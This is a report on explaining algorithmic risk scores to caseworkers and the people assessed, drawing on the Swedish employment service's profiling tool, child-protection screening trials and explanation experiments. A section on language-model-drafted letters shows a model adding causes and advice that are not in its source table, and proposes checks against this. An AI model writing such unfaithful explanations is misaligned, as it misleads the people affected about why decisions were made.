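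- Too near to the job market, so the person needs little support.
- Suitable for Prepare and Match.
- Too far away from the job market, so the person needs more support than the programme offers.

The service set the thresholds partly to control how many people joined, and adjusted them from time to time. A jobseeker could therefore get a different outcome from someone with an identical record who had applied a few months earlier.

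While caseworkers discussed the programme with the jobseeker, their screen showed the recommendation and ten ranked indicators, which the service called factors. They were instructed to follow the recommendation in most cases. To overturn a refusal, they had to contact a special working group, which rarely allowed exceptions.

Software then wrote the reasons for the decision from a template. The caseworker signed the letter but had instructions not to change the text. If the service refused a jobseeker, it gave written reasons only if the jobseeker asked.

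In a letter of acceptance, the service explained that it had used statistics to assess how close the person was to the job market, and that a supervisor at one of the providers would help them most. It then named the four factors that had contributed most, which in Berman's example were unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. A rule always put unemployment duration first, and LIME, which approximates the model around a single case, ranked the others.

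### What the letters left out

The letters named factors without giving their values. "Unemployment duration" could mean two weeks or two years, so a jobseeker couldn't tell whether the service had the right date. Berman contrasts them with a model letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about reducing someone's sickness benefit. It gives the hours the person has worked each week and the date they started, and explains that working more than half-time for over three months shows an improved ability to work. The recipient can dispute the hours or argue that they don't show an improvement.

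The letters also didn't give the direction of any factor's effect. Readers can sometimes work this out themselves. If a doctor recommends a flu vaccination to an 80-year-old "due to your age", the patient knows that flu is more dangerous for older people. But a 45-year-old who has been unemployed for a year and is accepted into the programme can't easily tell what "age" and "unemployment duration" contributed. Both might indicate a moderate distance from the job market, or one might indicate a short distance and the other a long one. Jobseekers who guess wrong may still believe they have understood the decision.

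Even adding "raised" or "lowered" would not fully solve this, because the programme was for people with middling job chances. A factor that lowers the job chance can make one person eligible by moving them out of the "too near" group and another ineligible by moving them into the "too far" group. The explanation therefore has to include the outcome on the other side of the threshold.

#### A factor that counted the other way

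In Berman's case, discussed earlier, the tool classed a 50-year-old as too near to the job market after two weeks of unemployment, and LIME's ranking explained the person's job chance but not the recommendation. This can reverse a factor's meaning. Suppose, for example, that age had lowered the person's job chance from 55% to 40%, and that the tool classed people as "too near" above 35% after two weeks of unemployment and above 60% after a year. Only the 40% comes from Berman; the other percentages are invented.

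| Case | Job chance | Limit for "too near" | Too near? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual jobseeker, unemployed for two weeks | 40% | 35% | Yes |
| The same person without the effect of age | 55% | 35% | Yes |
| The same job chance after a year of unemployment | 40% | 60% | No |

The jobseeker was refused because they had been unemployed for only a short time. Their age made acceptance more likely, but listing it in the letter would give the opposite impression. Berman suggests saying that the person's age increases their distance from the job market, but that their short period of unemployment indicates a short distance overall.

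A caseworker who sees the same ranking on screen could make the same mistake. In interviews for an earlier evaluation, one caseworker complained, "One cannot really figure out why one got a particular decision".

#### Thresholds and who made the assessment

Neither the letters nor the service's website mentioned the thresholds. If the service tightened them to save places, a jobseeker could be refused for that reason alone and still receive a letter about their own circumstances. Without knowing the thresholds, people also couldn't tell whether they had narrowly missed qualifying for the programme.

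The phrase "in your case" was inaccurate for the first factor, since every letter listed time unemployed first. Because a caseworker had signed the letter, a reader could easily assume the caseworker had also written the reasons.

Berman analysed the wording of the letters and the technical documents, but did not test the letters on jobseekers. Some jobseekers may have understood the letters better than he expects, or not have cared about the reasons for an offer they wanted. Either way, the letters left out the values and thresholds.

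### Berman's proposed wordings

Berman's first proposal is to keep the neural network and drop the list of factors, because he considers LIME's ranking too unreliable for a formal decision. The letter would explain that a statistical tool estimates the person's need for support, that the service's current enrolment criteria divide jobseekers into three groups, and that the caseworker agrees with the result. This explanation would describe the process more accurately but still give jobseekers no facts about themselves to check.

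Berman's second proposal requires changing the tool. The neural network estimated job chances without fully taking into account the length of the person's current spell of unemployment, which he compares to predicting dementia without considering age. If the model included this length, the service could report a single number. A letter might state that the person's need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the service recommends the programme for scores from 3 to 7. The jobseeker could then see how close they were to each limit.

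With a directly readable model, the service could give reasons taken from the model itself. In Berman's example, good local job prospects lower a person's need for support by 3 points, a relatively long period of unemployment raises it by 5, and looking for part-time work raises it by 2. In the letter, the service would still need to replace "relatively long" with the number of months.

The service had tested such models. A linear regression was right in 66% of cases and a small decision tree combined with six linear regressions in 74%, compared with 68% for the neural network. These figures assume the same limit on places. Without the limit, approving everyone would have been more accurate than any of the models, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

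### What changed in 2023, and what people learn in 2026

The service replaced the model in April 2023, after several reviews had found that it could be improved. The new model includes how long a person has been registered and estimates their chance of finding a job without the effect of employment programmes (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023).

A model that compares someone's record on one date with their employment six months later, as the first version did, can't separate these effects. If the person spent those months on a course, the result reflects both their own prospects and the course, which may have kept them from taking a job. Helgesson describes how the new model divides time into intervals and uses the person's indicators at the start of each. Statisticians call this a piecewise exponential survival model. It assumes a constant rate of finding work within each interval, and calculates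 the chance of having found work by the end as:

1 − e^−(rate₁ × length₁ + rate₂ × length₂ + …)

With invented rates of 0.10 a month for three months and 0.05 a month for the next three, the monthly rates add up to 0.45 and the chance of finding a job over the six months is 36%. A listed factor can now explain how the person would manage without a programme, which is closer to what a caseworker needs to know when deciding whether to offer one.

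Helgesson's slides give the new model's accuracy as 76%. However, 71% of the people in the test did not find a job, so predicting "no job" for everyone would have been 71% accurate. In a comparison with the first version, which reached 68%, the new model reached 74.9%.

#### On the caseworker's screen

According to Helgesson's slides from May 2024, caseworkers see the recommendation, its main factors and a payment level for the provider. Time registered is now part of the model, so an explanation method could rank it with the other indicators, and the service would no longer need a rule that puts it first. The slides don't describe how the service selects the factors, or whether caseworkers see each factor's value and direction.

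Caseworkers also have more formal discretion than before. Arbetsförmedlingen states that their overall assessment decides whether to offer the programme, whatever the tool recommends. But they can't change the payment level, which also affects the help a jobseeker gets. Providers must meet people at level B for 45 minutes every two weeks and people at level C for 60 minutes. The slides mention reasons only for the recommendation, so caseworkers may have no explanation for the payment level.

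Arbetsförmedlingen's *Insatser som leder till jobb* (2026), a short report on which programmes help people into work, refers to Prepare and Match as a current service and states that staff always make an individual assessment. It does not describe the tool or the screen.

#### On the public website

As of August 2026, the Swedish Public Employment Service says on its website that the tool's recommendation is one part of an employment officer's assessment. It describes the tool as profiling, based on how people with similar characteristics have fared. The service has replaced the phrase "too far away from the job market" with "needing in-depth support", and tells jobseekers that it will investigate this need further.

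The page lists the data the tool uses but doesn't mention thresholds or how any item affects the result. An earlier page on the service's website, *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, did explain the effect of one item, stating that long registration indicated that a person was further from the job market. None of these documents includes a decision letter from after the 2023 change, so it is unclear whether letters in 2026 still name four factors without values.

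### Five explanations for child-protection screeners

Berman studied reasons an agency had already written. In the Sibyl project, Zytek and colleagues instead asked the people who would use the explanations what they wanted. They worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in the Colorado county with the 461-indicator model described earlier.

The researchers first watched three teams decide on past referrals with only a score from 1 to 20. The teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their own judgement. One team did not understand the score well enough to use it accurately and told the researchers, "wish we knew how we got to the score". Another looked at a family's history again because of an unexpectedly high score.

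Zytek and colleagues then designed five kinds of explanation. Screeners objected to one of them, a page of similar past cases, because basing a decision on another family's history could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies, so the researchers left it out of the formal study. They tested the other four with 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists who had no screening experience. Participants read descriptions of alleged abuse, looked at the score and the explanations, decided whether to investigate, and reported what had helped.

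| Explanation | What it showed | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | Each indicator's contribution to this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | The new score if an entry changed | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past distributions | Indicator values and removal rates among past cases with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Overall importance | The indicators that matter most across all cases | 0% | 0% |

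The percentages are shares of the 73 case analyses by screeners and the 75 by the other participants. Screeners have five to ten minutes for a case and spend most of that time on its details, so a page about the model in general is of little use to them then. They thought overall importance and past distributions would be more useful in training, and the sandbox more useful to supervisors reviewing decisions.

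#### What the preference shows about decisions

The result is good evidence that screeners want reasons specific to the case they are reviewing, but it doesn't show that those reasons improve decisions. Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether participants made the right choice, because they had paired real descriptions of alleged abuse with artificially generated indicator values, so no real outcomes existed. The pairing may also have caused some of the contradictions that confused participants. The case details page was the default, which probably gave it an advantage.

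People may also prefer an explanation because it confirms what they already think. The most common reason participants gave for trusting the model was that its score matched their intuition. Such agreement reassures a screener even when the screener and the model make the same mistake about a family.

Participants without screening experience liked the case details almost as much as screeners did but relied on the model far more. They reported using it "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One of them could not follow a case description and deferred to the model completely. People who rate an explanation similarly can therefore differ widely in how much they rely on the model.

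### Wording and layout

Screeners' comments led to several changes that other agencies could copy. Zytek and colleagues used "factor" because it was more familiar to screeners than "feature". They also avoided "positive contribution", which means a higher score to an analyst but sounds like good news to a screener. The display instead used "risk factors" and "protective factors", with arrows and colours showing whether each factor raised or lowered the score.

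The label "protective" can mislead, because an indicator may lower a score without protecting anyone. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered the risk score considerably and could not imagine why that would be protective. The agency may have had little earlier contact with such families, and so had incomplete records. "Lowers the score" would be accurate in every case, and a missing entry should have its own label so that staff know to fill it in.

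Yes-or-no indicators caused confusion when the screen showed entries like "child has siblings: false". The researchers replaced these with true statements, such as "child does not have siblings". For numbers, the screen should show the recorded value and, if the model uses bands, the band. A caseworker who reads "aged 58 (over 55)" can check the age and see that 57 would give the same result.

Zytek and colleagues warn that people could give too much weight to the entries they see first in a list, so sorting from the most protective factor to the most risky might lead to different decisions than the reverse. They did not test this. Their layout shows protective and risk factors side by side, so neither group is above the other.

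A sandbox, where people can change an entry to see the new score, also encourages them to assume that the model shows causes. Screeners asked for explanations of what could reduce a child's risk, which this model can't provide. An agency could print below the sandbox, "This shows how the score would change, not what would happen to the family".

### Explanations written by language models

A template like the Swedish one produces the same sentences for everyone, so staff can check it once. But it is poorly suited to explaining combinations, such as a period of unemployment that counts for more because the person is older. A language model could write a separate paragraph for each case. The agency's software would still compute the contributions. It would then give the language model a table of the indicators, their values and contributions, the reference group and the threshold, along with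 instructions to put the table into plain language.

The language model should not work out why the score is high. Its text can only be as faithful to the risk model as the table is. If two overlapping indicators split their points, so that age wrongly ranks first in the table, the language model will write a convincing paragraph that also puts age first.

Fluent text can also go beyond the table. In the invented employment model from the earlier sections, the jobseeker with a score of 70 has contributions of 30 points for over a year out of work, 20 for being over 55 and 10 for having no qualification. Suppose the language model writes:

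> The score is high mainly because this person has been out of work for over a year, which puts employers off. Age and the lack of a qualification add to the risk, so a training course would help.

The factors, their order and their directions are all correct. But the table contains no information about employers' attitudes or the effect of training. A check that compared only the names and order of the factors would pass this paragraph.

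#### Checking the text

An agency can check each draft against the table in stages:

1. Ordinary software compares every number and indicator in the text with the table, and rejects drafts with wrong, missing or extra entries.
2. A second language model splits the text into single claims, such as "age raised the score". Software then compares each claim's direction and rank with the table.
3. Any claim without a matching row goes to a member of staff. These will often be about causes, advice or the person's future.
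4. For a sample of cases, staff who have not seen the table try to reconstruct it from the text. If they can't, the text is unclear even if every sentence is true.

These checks will still miss some errors. Suppose an agency produces 10,000 drafts a year and 200 of them (2%) contain an error. If the checks catch 95% of the faulty drafts and wrongly reject 3% of the correct ones, staff will have to review 190 faulty drafts and 294 correct ones. The other 10 faulty drafts will be sent out as letters.

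A spot check of 500 randomly chosen letters that passed would have at most about a 50% chance of including any of those 10. Analysts can measure the catch rate more efficiently by planting errors in correct drafts, for example by changing "raised" to "lowered", and counting how many the checks find.

A simpler option for formal letters is to write a phrase for each indicator and direction in advance. A language model can help draft the phrases, and staff can approve them all before the software uses any. People with the same record then get the same reasons. This approach is less flexible, but the agency can write extra phrases for the few combinations of indicators that matter most.

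#### Answering follow-up questions

Berman proposes letting jobseekers ask questions such as "What if I move to Stockholm?" A language model could help by turning the question into a change to the jobseeker's record. The answer must then come from rerunning the risk model with the new municipality, because the language model could otherwise give a plausible guess. The reply would also need a reminder that a better score does not mean moving would lead to a job.

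### A weak and a better explanation of the same case

The jobseeker with a score of 70 has been out of work for 14 months, is 58 and has no qualification. The service recommends intensive support at a score of 50 or more. A letter in the style of the Swedish ones might read:

> We used statistics to help assess your situation. We believe intensive support is right for you. The main factors were your time out of work, your age and your education.

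A better explanation would differ for the caseworker and the jobseeker. The caseworker needs to check the entries quickly and see which ones affect the recommendation:

> **Score: 70. Recommendation: offer intensive support (threshold: 50).**
>
> | Recorded entry | Effect on the score | Score if the opposite were true |
> |---|---|---|
> | Out of work for 14 months (over a year) | Raises it by 30 | 30: no recommendation |
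> | Aged 58 (over 55) | Raises it by 20 | 40: no recommendation |
> | No qualification | Raises it by 10 | 60: same recommendation |
>
> The effects are measured against someone who has been out of work for a year or less, is 55 or younger and has a qualification. That person would score 10. Being out of work for over a year raises the score more for people over 55, so changing one entry can lower the score by more than the points shown beside it.
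>
> Of every 100 past jobseekers who scored between 65 and 75, 68 were still out of work a year later and 32 had found work.
>
> The model has no information about job offers, caring responsibilities or anything the jobseeker tells you. It does not predict whether intensive support will help.

The figures of 68 and 32 are invented. An agency would have to take real ones from its own past cases and keep them up to date. In *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) argue that this kind of information helps staff judge how far to rely on a prediction and helps the people concerned see whether their case is borderline and worth contesting. For a jobseeker with a score of 51, the screen should also show that a change of two points would reverse the recommendation.

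The letter can leave out the points, which make sense only with the reference person, and concentrate on facts that the jobseeker can correct:

> We are offering you intensive support. Your caseworker made this decision after meeting you and agreed with a statistical tool's recommendation. The tool estimates the risk that someone will still be out of work in a year. Your score was 70. We recommend intensive support to people who score 50 or more, a limit that depends partly on how many places we have. Three facts in our records raised your score: you have been out of work for 14 months, you are 58 and you have no qualification. Please tell us if any of these is wrong. If you had been out of work for a year or less, or were 55 or younger, the tool would not have recommended this support. Having a qualification would not, on its own, have changed the recommendation. The tool can be wrong about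 individuals. About 32 in 100 people with similar scores find work within a year. It does not use information about job offers, caring responsibilities or what you told us at the meeting, but your caseworker can take these into account.

The second sentence is true only if the caseworker agreed with the tool, a condition Berman also attaches to his own wording. The service would therefore need a separate letter for cases where the caseworker overrode the tool, with space for the caseworker's reasons.

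## Measuring how scores and explanations change caseworkers' decisions

An accurate, clearly worded list of main indicators can still lead caseworkers to worse decisions. To test for this, researchers need to give two groups of caseworkers the same scores, show the list to only one group, and find out what later happened to the people scored. Wan and colleagues ran such an experiment at the European employment service whose six-entry lists were discussed earlier. Studies in child-protection agencies have mostly tested scores without reasons, so they show how well staff can do with scores alone.

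### The employment-service experiment

The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at six job centres. Counsellors had to rate each newly registered jobseeker's risk of spending a year or more involuntarily out of work as low, medium or high. The screen showed the model's rating and the probability it was based on. For the 79 counsellors at three of the centres, it also listed six indicators with large SHAP contributions and showed whether each raised or lowered the risk. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw no list. Counsellors could keep the model's rating or replace it, and they rated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. The researchers collected the jobseekers' outcomes in December 2021.

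*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results. The list had a small positive effect on counsellors' confidence and a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. But a negligible average effect can include harm in some cases. If a list lowered accuracy by 10 points in one case out of ten and changed nothing in the others, overall accuracy would fall by only 1 point.

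#### When the list included college education

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, looked for an indicator on which the model and the counsellors disagreed. Using data from the three centres without lists, they ran one regression to identify the indicators that were associated with a high rating from the model, and another to identify those that led counsellors to change the rating. The model tended to give people with a college education a higher risk rating, while counsellors tended to lower it.

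The researchers then identified which of the 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk had college education among the top six indicators. They did this for both groups of centres, including those where nobody saw the list. A counsellor's final rating counted as correct if it was high and the person became long-term unemployed, or if it was medium or low and the person did not.

Adding up the coefficients in their regressions gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between centres with and without the list:

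| Cases the model rated high-risk | College education not among the six | College education among the six |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | −3.5 | −13.9 |
| Counsellor kept the high rating | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| Counsellor lowered the rating | +2.3 | −19.2 |

The main result is the 10.4-point gap in the first row. Counsellors who saw a list were slightly less accurate in general, and much less accurate when the list included college education. The regressions control for the risk score and time of year.

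The loss was greatest when counsellors overruled the model. Wan and colleagues think the list draws counsellors' attention to the entry they disagree with and away from everything else. A counsellor who reads that a degree raises someone's risk might dismiss the whole rating, along with good reasons for it such as the person's age. The experiment did not record what counsellors looked at, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

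The last two rows are also weaker evidence than the first. Counsellors decided whether to overrule the model after seeing the list, so the list may have changed which cases they overruled. The cases in the bottom row may therefore differ between the two groups of centres in ways unrelated to how well counsellors reasoned.

A faithfulness test would not catch this problem, because the entry could describe the model correctly. Wan and colleagues suggest explaining to counsellors why the model links college education to higher risk, and telling them which of their ratings turned out to be wrong. The counsellors in the experiment received no such feedback. The researchers also point out that in another setting the staff's belief could be right and the model's pattern wrong, in which case a list that exposed the conflict would help. An agency cannot know in advance whether its staff or the model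 will be right.

#### When the list matched counsellors' beliefs

In their 2022 paper on the same experiment, Wan and colleagues examined confidence. They used counsellors' final ratings to identify seven indicators that seemed to matter most to counsellors, including age, the end of a contract and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases where at least four of the model's top six indicators were among these seven with cases where none were. The averages below come from their regression.

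| Average confidence (1 to 5) | List shown | List not shown |
|---|---|---|
| None of the six matched | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| At least four matched | 3.77 | 3.73 |

Wan and colleagues describe the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Showing the list raised confidence in matching cases by 0.28 points relative to the others. Most of that difference arose because counsellors became less confident when they saw a list of unfamiliar reasons (top row). A matching list made them only 0.03 points more confident than no list. The 0.28-point difference also shrank to 0.03 points when the comparison group included lists with up to two matches.

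The seven indicators are an imperfect measure of belief. Counsellors had already seen the model's rating when they chose their own, so their choices partly reflect the model. Three of the seven also concern age, so a list could match well by repeating one fact in different forms.

Even so, uneven confidence can lead to unfair treatment. Wan and colleagues give the example of a counsellor who must divide scarce help between two people at equally high risk and favours the one whose rating they feel more certain about. Being a non-EU citizen was among the indicators that led counsellors to raise the model's rating. When they raised a rating, a list with at least two such indicators increased their confidence by 0.27 points compared with a list with none. A list can therefore make counsellors more confident in a belief about a group without giving them better grounds for it.

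Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the 2024 analysis too. Counsellors who saw college education on the list and kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident than counsellors who saw no list, but the accuracy table shows no sign that they were right more often.

#### Only six centres

The researchers could not randomise individual counsellors for technical reasons, so they randomised whole job centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if the actual choice produced the largest negative effect of all 20, chance alone would produce that result 1 time in 20. The published results look far more certain because the tests treat thousands of individual cases as the evidence. For example, the randomisation test in the 2022 paper draws from individual cases instead of reassigning centres.

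One large centre also handled 13,139 (62%) of the 21,261 registrations in the group without lists during the experiment. Anything unusual about its staff or local job market would strongly affect the comparison.

Wan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a general difference between centres explains the effect on confidence. Counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, experience and gender, although they differed in how many jobseekers they saw each month. The effect was also larger when the lists being compared differed more in overlap, and a general difference between centres would not produce that pattern. The same objection is also weaker against the finding about college education, because that finding compares two kinds of case within each group of centres. If counsellors at one centre were worse at predicting in general, they would be worse at both kinds.

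This protection fails if graduates in particular fared differently near different centres. The pandemic, which reached Europe halfway through the experiment, could have caused such a difference. If graduates near the centres with lists took longer to find work, counsellors who lowered those graduates' ratings would have been wrong more often, with or without a list on their screens. The experiment therefore gives an agency good reason to test its own list, but it does not establish that such lists generally do harm.

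### A score without reasons in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomised families instead of offices. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could look up risk scores only for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children, and a family that was reported again stayed in its original group.

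The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the likelihood that a child would enter foster care within two years. It mostly summarised the household's earlier contact with child protection, which the team could also look up, and did not use the current allegation. Workers knew this, but the screen did not explain individual scores. They all had to agree on what to do, and consulting the score was voluntary. According to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions for which it was available.

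#### Effects on children

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated them. They combined six kinds of visit, such as injuries and emergency admissions, into one index. Access to the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how much children typically differ. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from an average of 0.166 per child to 0.132.

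The evidence for these effects is moderate. If the score had no effect, a difference in the index at least this large would arise by chance 4.6% of the time. For injuries alone the figure is 6.8%, above the usual 5% limit. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the decreases meets that limit on its own. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not how they would combine them. Counting relevant visits instead of using the index gave a weaker result. The trial found no clear effect on new reports or removals.

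#### How teams used the score

Teams with access to the score investigated about 30% of referrals, much the same share as without it, and a high score did not make an investigation noticeably more likely. However, they chose different families to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer later hospital visits involving harm when the team had the score, although this result is less certain.

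To find out why, Grimon and Mills examined the teams' written notes. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention matters such as siblings and custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The researchers suggest that a quick summary of a family's history freed workers to consider how the latest allegation fitted into it. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

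These results set a demanding standard for a list of main indicators. The teams seem to have benefited from the score by thinking about information the model did not have. A list might help them do this, for example by showing that a high score is based entirely on events from ten years ago. But it could also lead teams to spend the few minutes they have discussing the model's reasons. Nobody in the trial saw a list, so we cannot tell from it which effect would be larger.

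The trial suggests that staff can use a score well if they understand the model in general terms. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool summarised history and did not measure every kind of future risk. A short, permanent note about what the model leaves out may provide much of the benefit agencies hope to get from giving reasons for each score, at lower cost.

#### Effects on different groups

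When teams did not see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. The two rates were similar when teams saw the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Differences in harm between groups also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but these changes could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how the statistical software combined several regressions. They also withdrew a finding about high-scoring children that arose because the sample included 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. An agency without a statistician to check such details could easily have acted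 on either result.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened under a rule of investigating the highest-scoring 30% of children. The county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did on their own. Teams with the score did about as well on child harm as the rule would have, even under assumptions that favoured the rule. The estimate supports leaving the decision with staff, though it depends on assumptions about how much an investigation helps a child.

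### Morning and afternoon teams

A score may also have little effect, or an effect that fades. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. For technical reasons, only the teams that met in the morning could see it. The researchers report that the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals but had no such effect on high-risk ones, and that its effect shrank over time while teams consulted it more often.

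After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, even though the average risk score was the same. The researchers do not know how large this gap was before the launch, because the older records do not reliably show when a team met. They describe a method that compares the change among morning teams with the change among afternoon teams, yet they say in their discussion of limitations that the unreliable timestamps made this method impossible. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, because the reported effects could partly reflect other differences between the two sessions.

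In a separate analysis, Haim and Vaithianathan tested whether the way a score is presented affects decisions. The screen showed a coloured category beside the number, from green for very low risk to red for very high. They compared referrals just below and just above each colour boundary, where the model's estimates are almost the same but the colours differ. Teams investigated more often when a referral fell just inside red rather than just inside orange. Most other boundaries made no difference, though at the lowest one teams investigated slightly less often above the line than below it.

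The results at the red boundary suggest that a label can change a decision even when the risk has barely changed. This fits the finding by Wildeman and colleagues that caseworkers in Douglas County disregarded mid-range scores. An agency that adds a list of reasons and new colours at the same time could mistake the effect of the colours for the effect of the list.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

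After Allegheny County launched its screening tool in 2016, a software fault caused it to show some wrong scores for a time. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the records held a real count, such as the number of earlier events in a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses this fault to test whether call screeners followed the tool blindly. The researchers later recalculated the scores, compared them with the ones screeners had seen, and checked how often screeners followed the tool when the score shown was correct and when it was wrong.

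After the launch, screeners' decisions overall moved closer to the scores, so the tool influenced them. But screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was wrong. When a score was too low, they generally still recognised the families who needed an investigation. They did less well when a wrong score triggered the rule that a supervisor must approve a decision not to investigate. In those cases they tended slightly to follow the tool, though they still overruled it appropriately most of the time.

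Screeners could correct the scores because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the official records the model used. Most errors were also mild, so the displayed score was usually still a reasonable guide. The study is weaker evidence about large errors, or about agencies where caseworkers see only the score.

The families with wrong scores were not a random sample either, because a false zero changes a score only if the true number is above zero. The fault therefore mainly affected families with a longer record. Screeners may have found risk easier to recognise in those families than in others.

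#### Whether a list would have helped

Screeners managed this without any list of main indicators. A list might have exposed the fault sooner, but only if it was designed to allow for missing entries. For example, suppose the jobseeker with a score of 70 in the invented employment model from earlier sections has been out of work for 14 months, but a fault records this as zero. The score falls to 30.

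| Reference | Entry for time out of work | Over 55 | No qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with none of the three indicators | None | +10 | +10 |
| The average over all jobseekers | −9.6 | +10.4 | +6 |

With the first reference, the list omits the most important fact about this person, and the counsellor would have to notice that it is missing. With the second, the screen can show "out of work for a year or less: lowers the score by 9.6". A counsellor who has just heard about 14 months of job-hunting would immediately recognise the error. A list showing only the indicators that raise the score would hide it even with the second reference.

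Staff who get no reasons for a score tend to infer their own, as Allegheny screeners did by rerunning the tool with altered entries. A screener who learns this way sees only a few cases and can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Some explanation of how the model works would therefore be useful in training, even if an experiment showed that lists of main indicators for individual cases do not improve decisions.

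### Over-reliance and selective reliance

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, such as when a screener dismisses a worrying call because the score is low, and errors of commission, such as when a screener sends an investigator to a family because the score is high, although the caller's account gives no cause for concern. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

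Selective reliance is harder to detect, because a caseworker may follow the tool about as often as is warranted, but in the wrong cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites two examples from American courts. In Maryland, clerical errors made some sentencing recommendations too low and others too high. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. In another study, judges deciding on bail overruled ratings of low and moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

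A list of reasons could encourage this kind of selection by giving the caseworker something to agree or disagree with in every case. The confidence results from the employment service are consistent with that concern, but they do not prove that counsellors followed the model more often when they liked its reasons, because confidence is different from agreement.

In Allegheny, however, screeners overruled the tool at similar rates across racial and income groups. Disparities stayed about the same after the launch, and they were substantially smaller than they would have been if screeners had followed the algorithm alone. Selective reliance therefore depends on the setting, so an agency has to measure it among its own staff.

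Agencies also have good reason not to force staff to follow the model. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* that counsellors in Flanders appear to know useful things about jobseekers' prospects that the risk score does not capture. If a list of main indicators persuades such counsellors to follow the score more closely, the agency could lose that knowledge.

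A list of main indicators can affect a decision only if caseworkers are free to make that decision. Under the Swedish rules of 2020, caseworkers could rarely overturn refusals, so even the best explanation could have changed few of them. Caseworkers now have more discretion over who joins the programme, so a test of explanations in Sweden would have to focus on that decision.

### Running a local test

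Amarasinghe and colleagues note that explanation methods have not been shown to be useful in real work, which makes it hard for agencies to choose one with confidence. An agency that already uses a score can test whether a list helps by showing it to only some caseworkers and keeping the score, threshold, colours and training the same for everyone. If it also wants to know whether the score itself is useful, it needs a third group that sees neither the score nor the list.

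#### How many offices

Suppose caseworkers who see only the score make the right decision 60% of the time, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. If it could randomise every decision separately, it would need about 1,470 decisions in each group. Decisions in one office resemble one another, however, because colleagues share a manager, habits and a local job market. If the agency randomises whole offices, the number it needs in each group is:

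offices = n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m

Here n is 1,470, m is the number of decisions per office, and ρ is the share of the variation in accuracy that comes from differences between offices. Even a ρ of 0.01 makes a large difference:

| Decisions per office | Offices needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 500 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 15 |

Collecting more cases from the same few offices soon stops helping. With three offices in each group, as in the employment-service experiment, and the same ρ, an agency could reliably detect a difference in overall accuracy only if it was about 11 points or more, however many cases it collected. In practice the difference would have to be larger, because the agency can't estimate well how much offices vary from only three in each group.

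An agency with too few offices has other options, each with a drawback:

- It can randomise caseworkers within each office, but those who see lists may pass on what they learn to their colleagues.
- It can randomise families or jobseekers, as in Colorado. Each caseworker then sees lists for some people and may apply their lessons to the rest, which would make the list look less useful than it is.
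- It can have every office work with the list for some months and without it for others, in random order. This removes lasting differences between offices, but caseworkers cannot forget what they have already seen.

When the same people come back, each person should stay in one trial group. Grimon and Mills describe a trial at another agency that decided by team and day which cases got a score. Families were assigned again with each new report, so those reported several times were more likely to get a score at some point.

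#### What to record

Before the test starts, the agency should check that its systems reliably record the time of each decision, who made it and what was on the screen. The test depends heavily on these records, as the missing session times in the study of morning and afternoon teams show. Comparing the groups' decisions over a few months before the launch would also reveal existing differences between them.

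The software should compute and store a list for every case, even when nobody sees it. Wan and colleagues could examine the effect of "college education" only because they knew when it would have appeared on the lists at the other centres. Caseworkers in both groups could also enter a first judgement before they see the score. This would show how the score and the list change their minds, but it may also make them more reluctant to change, so every group has to follow the same routine.

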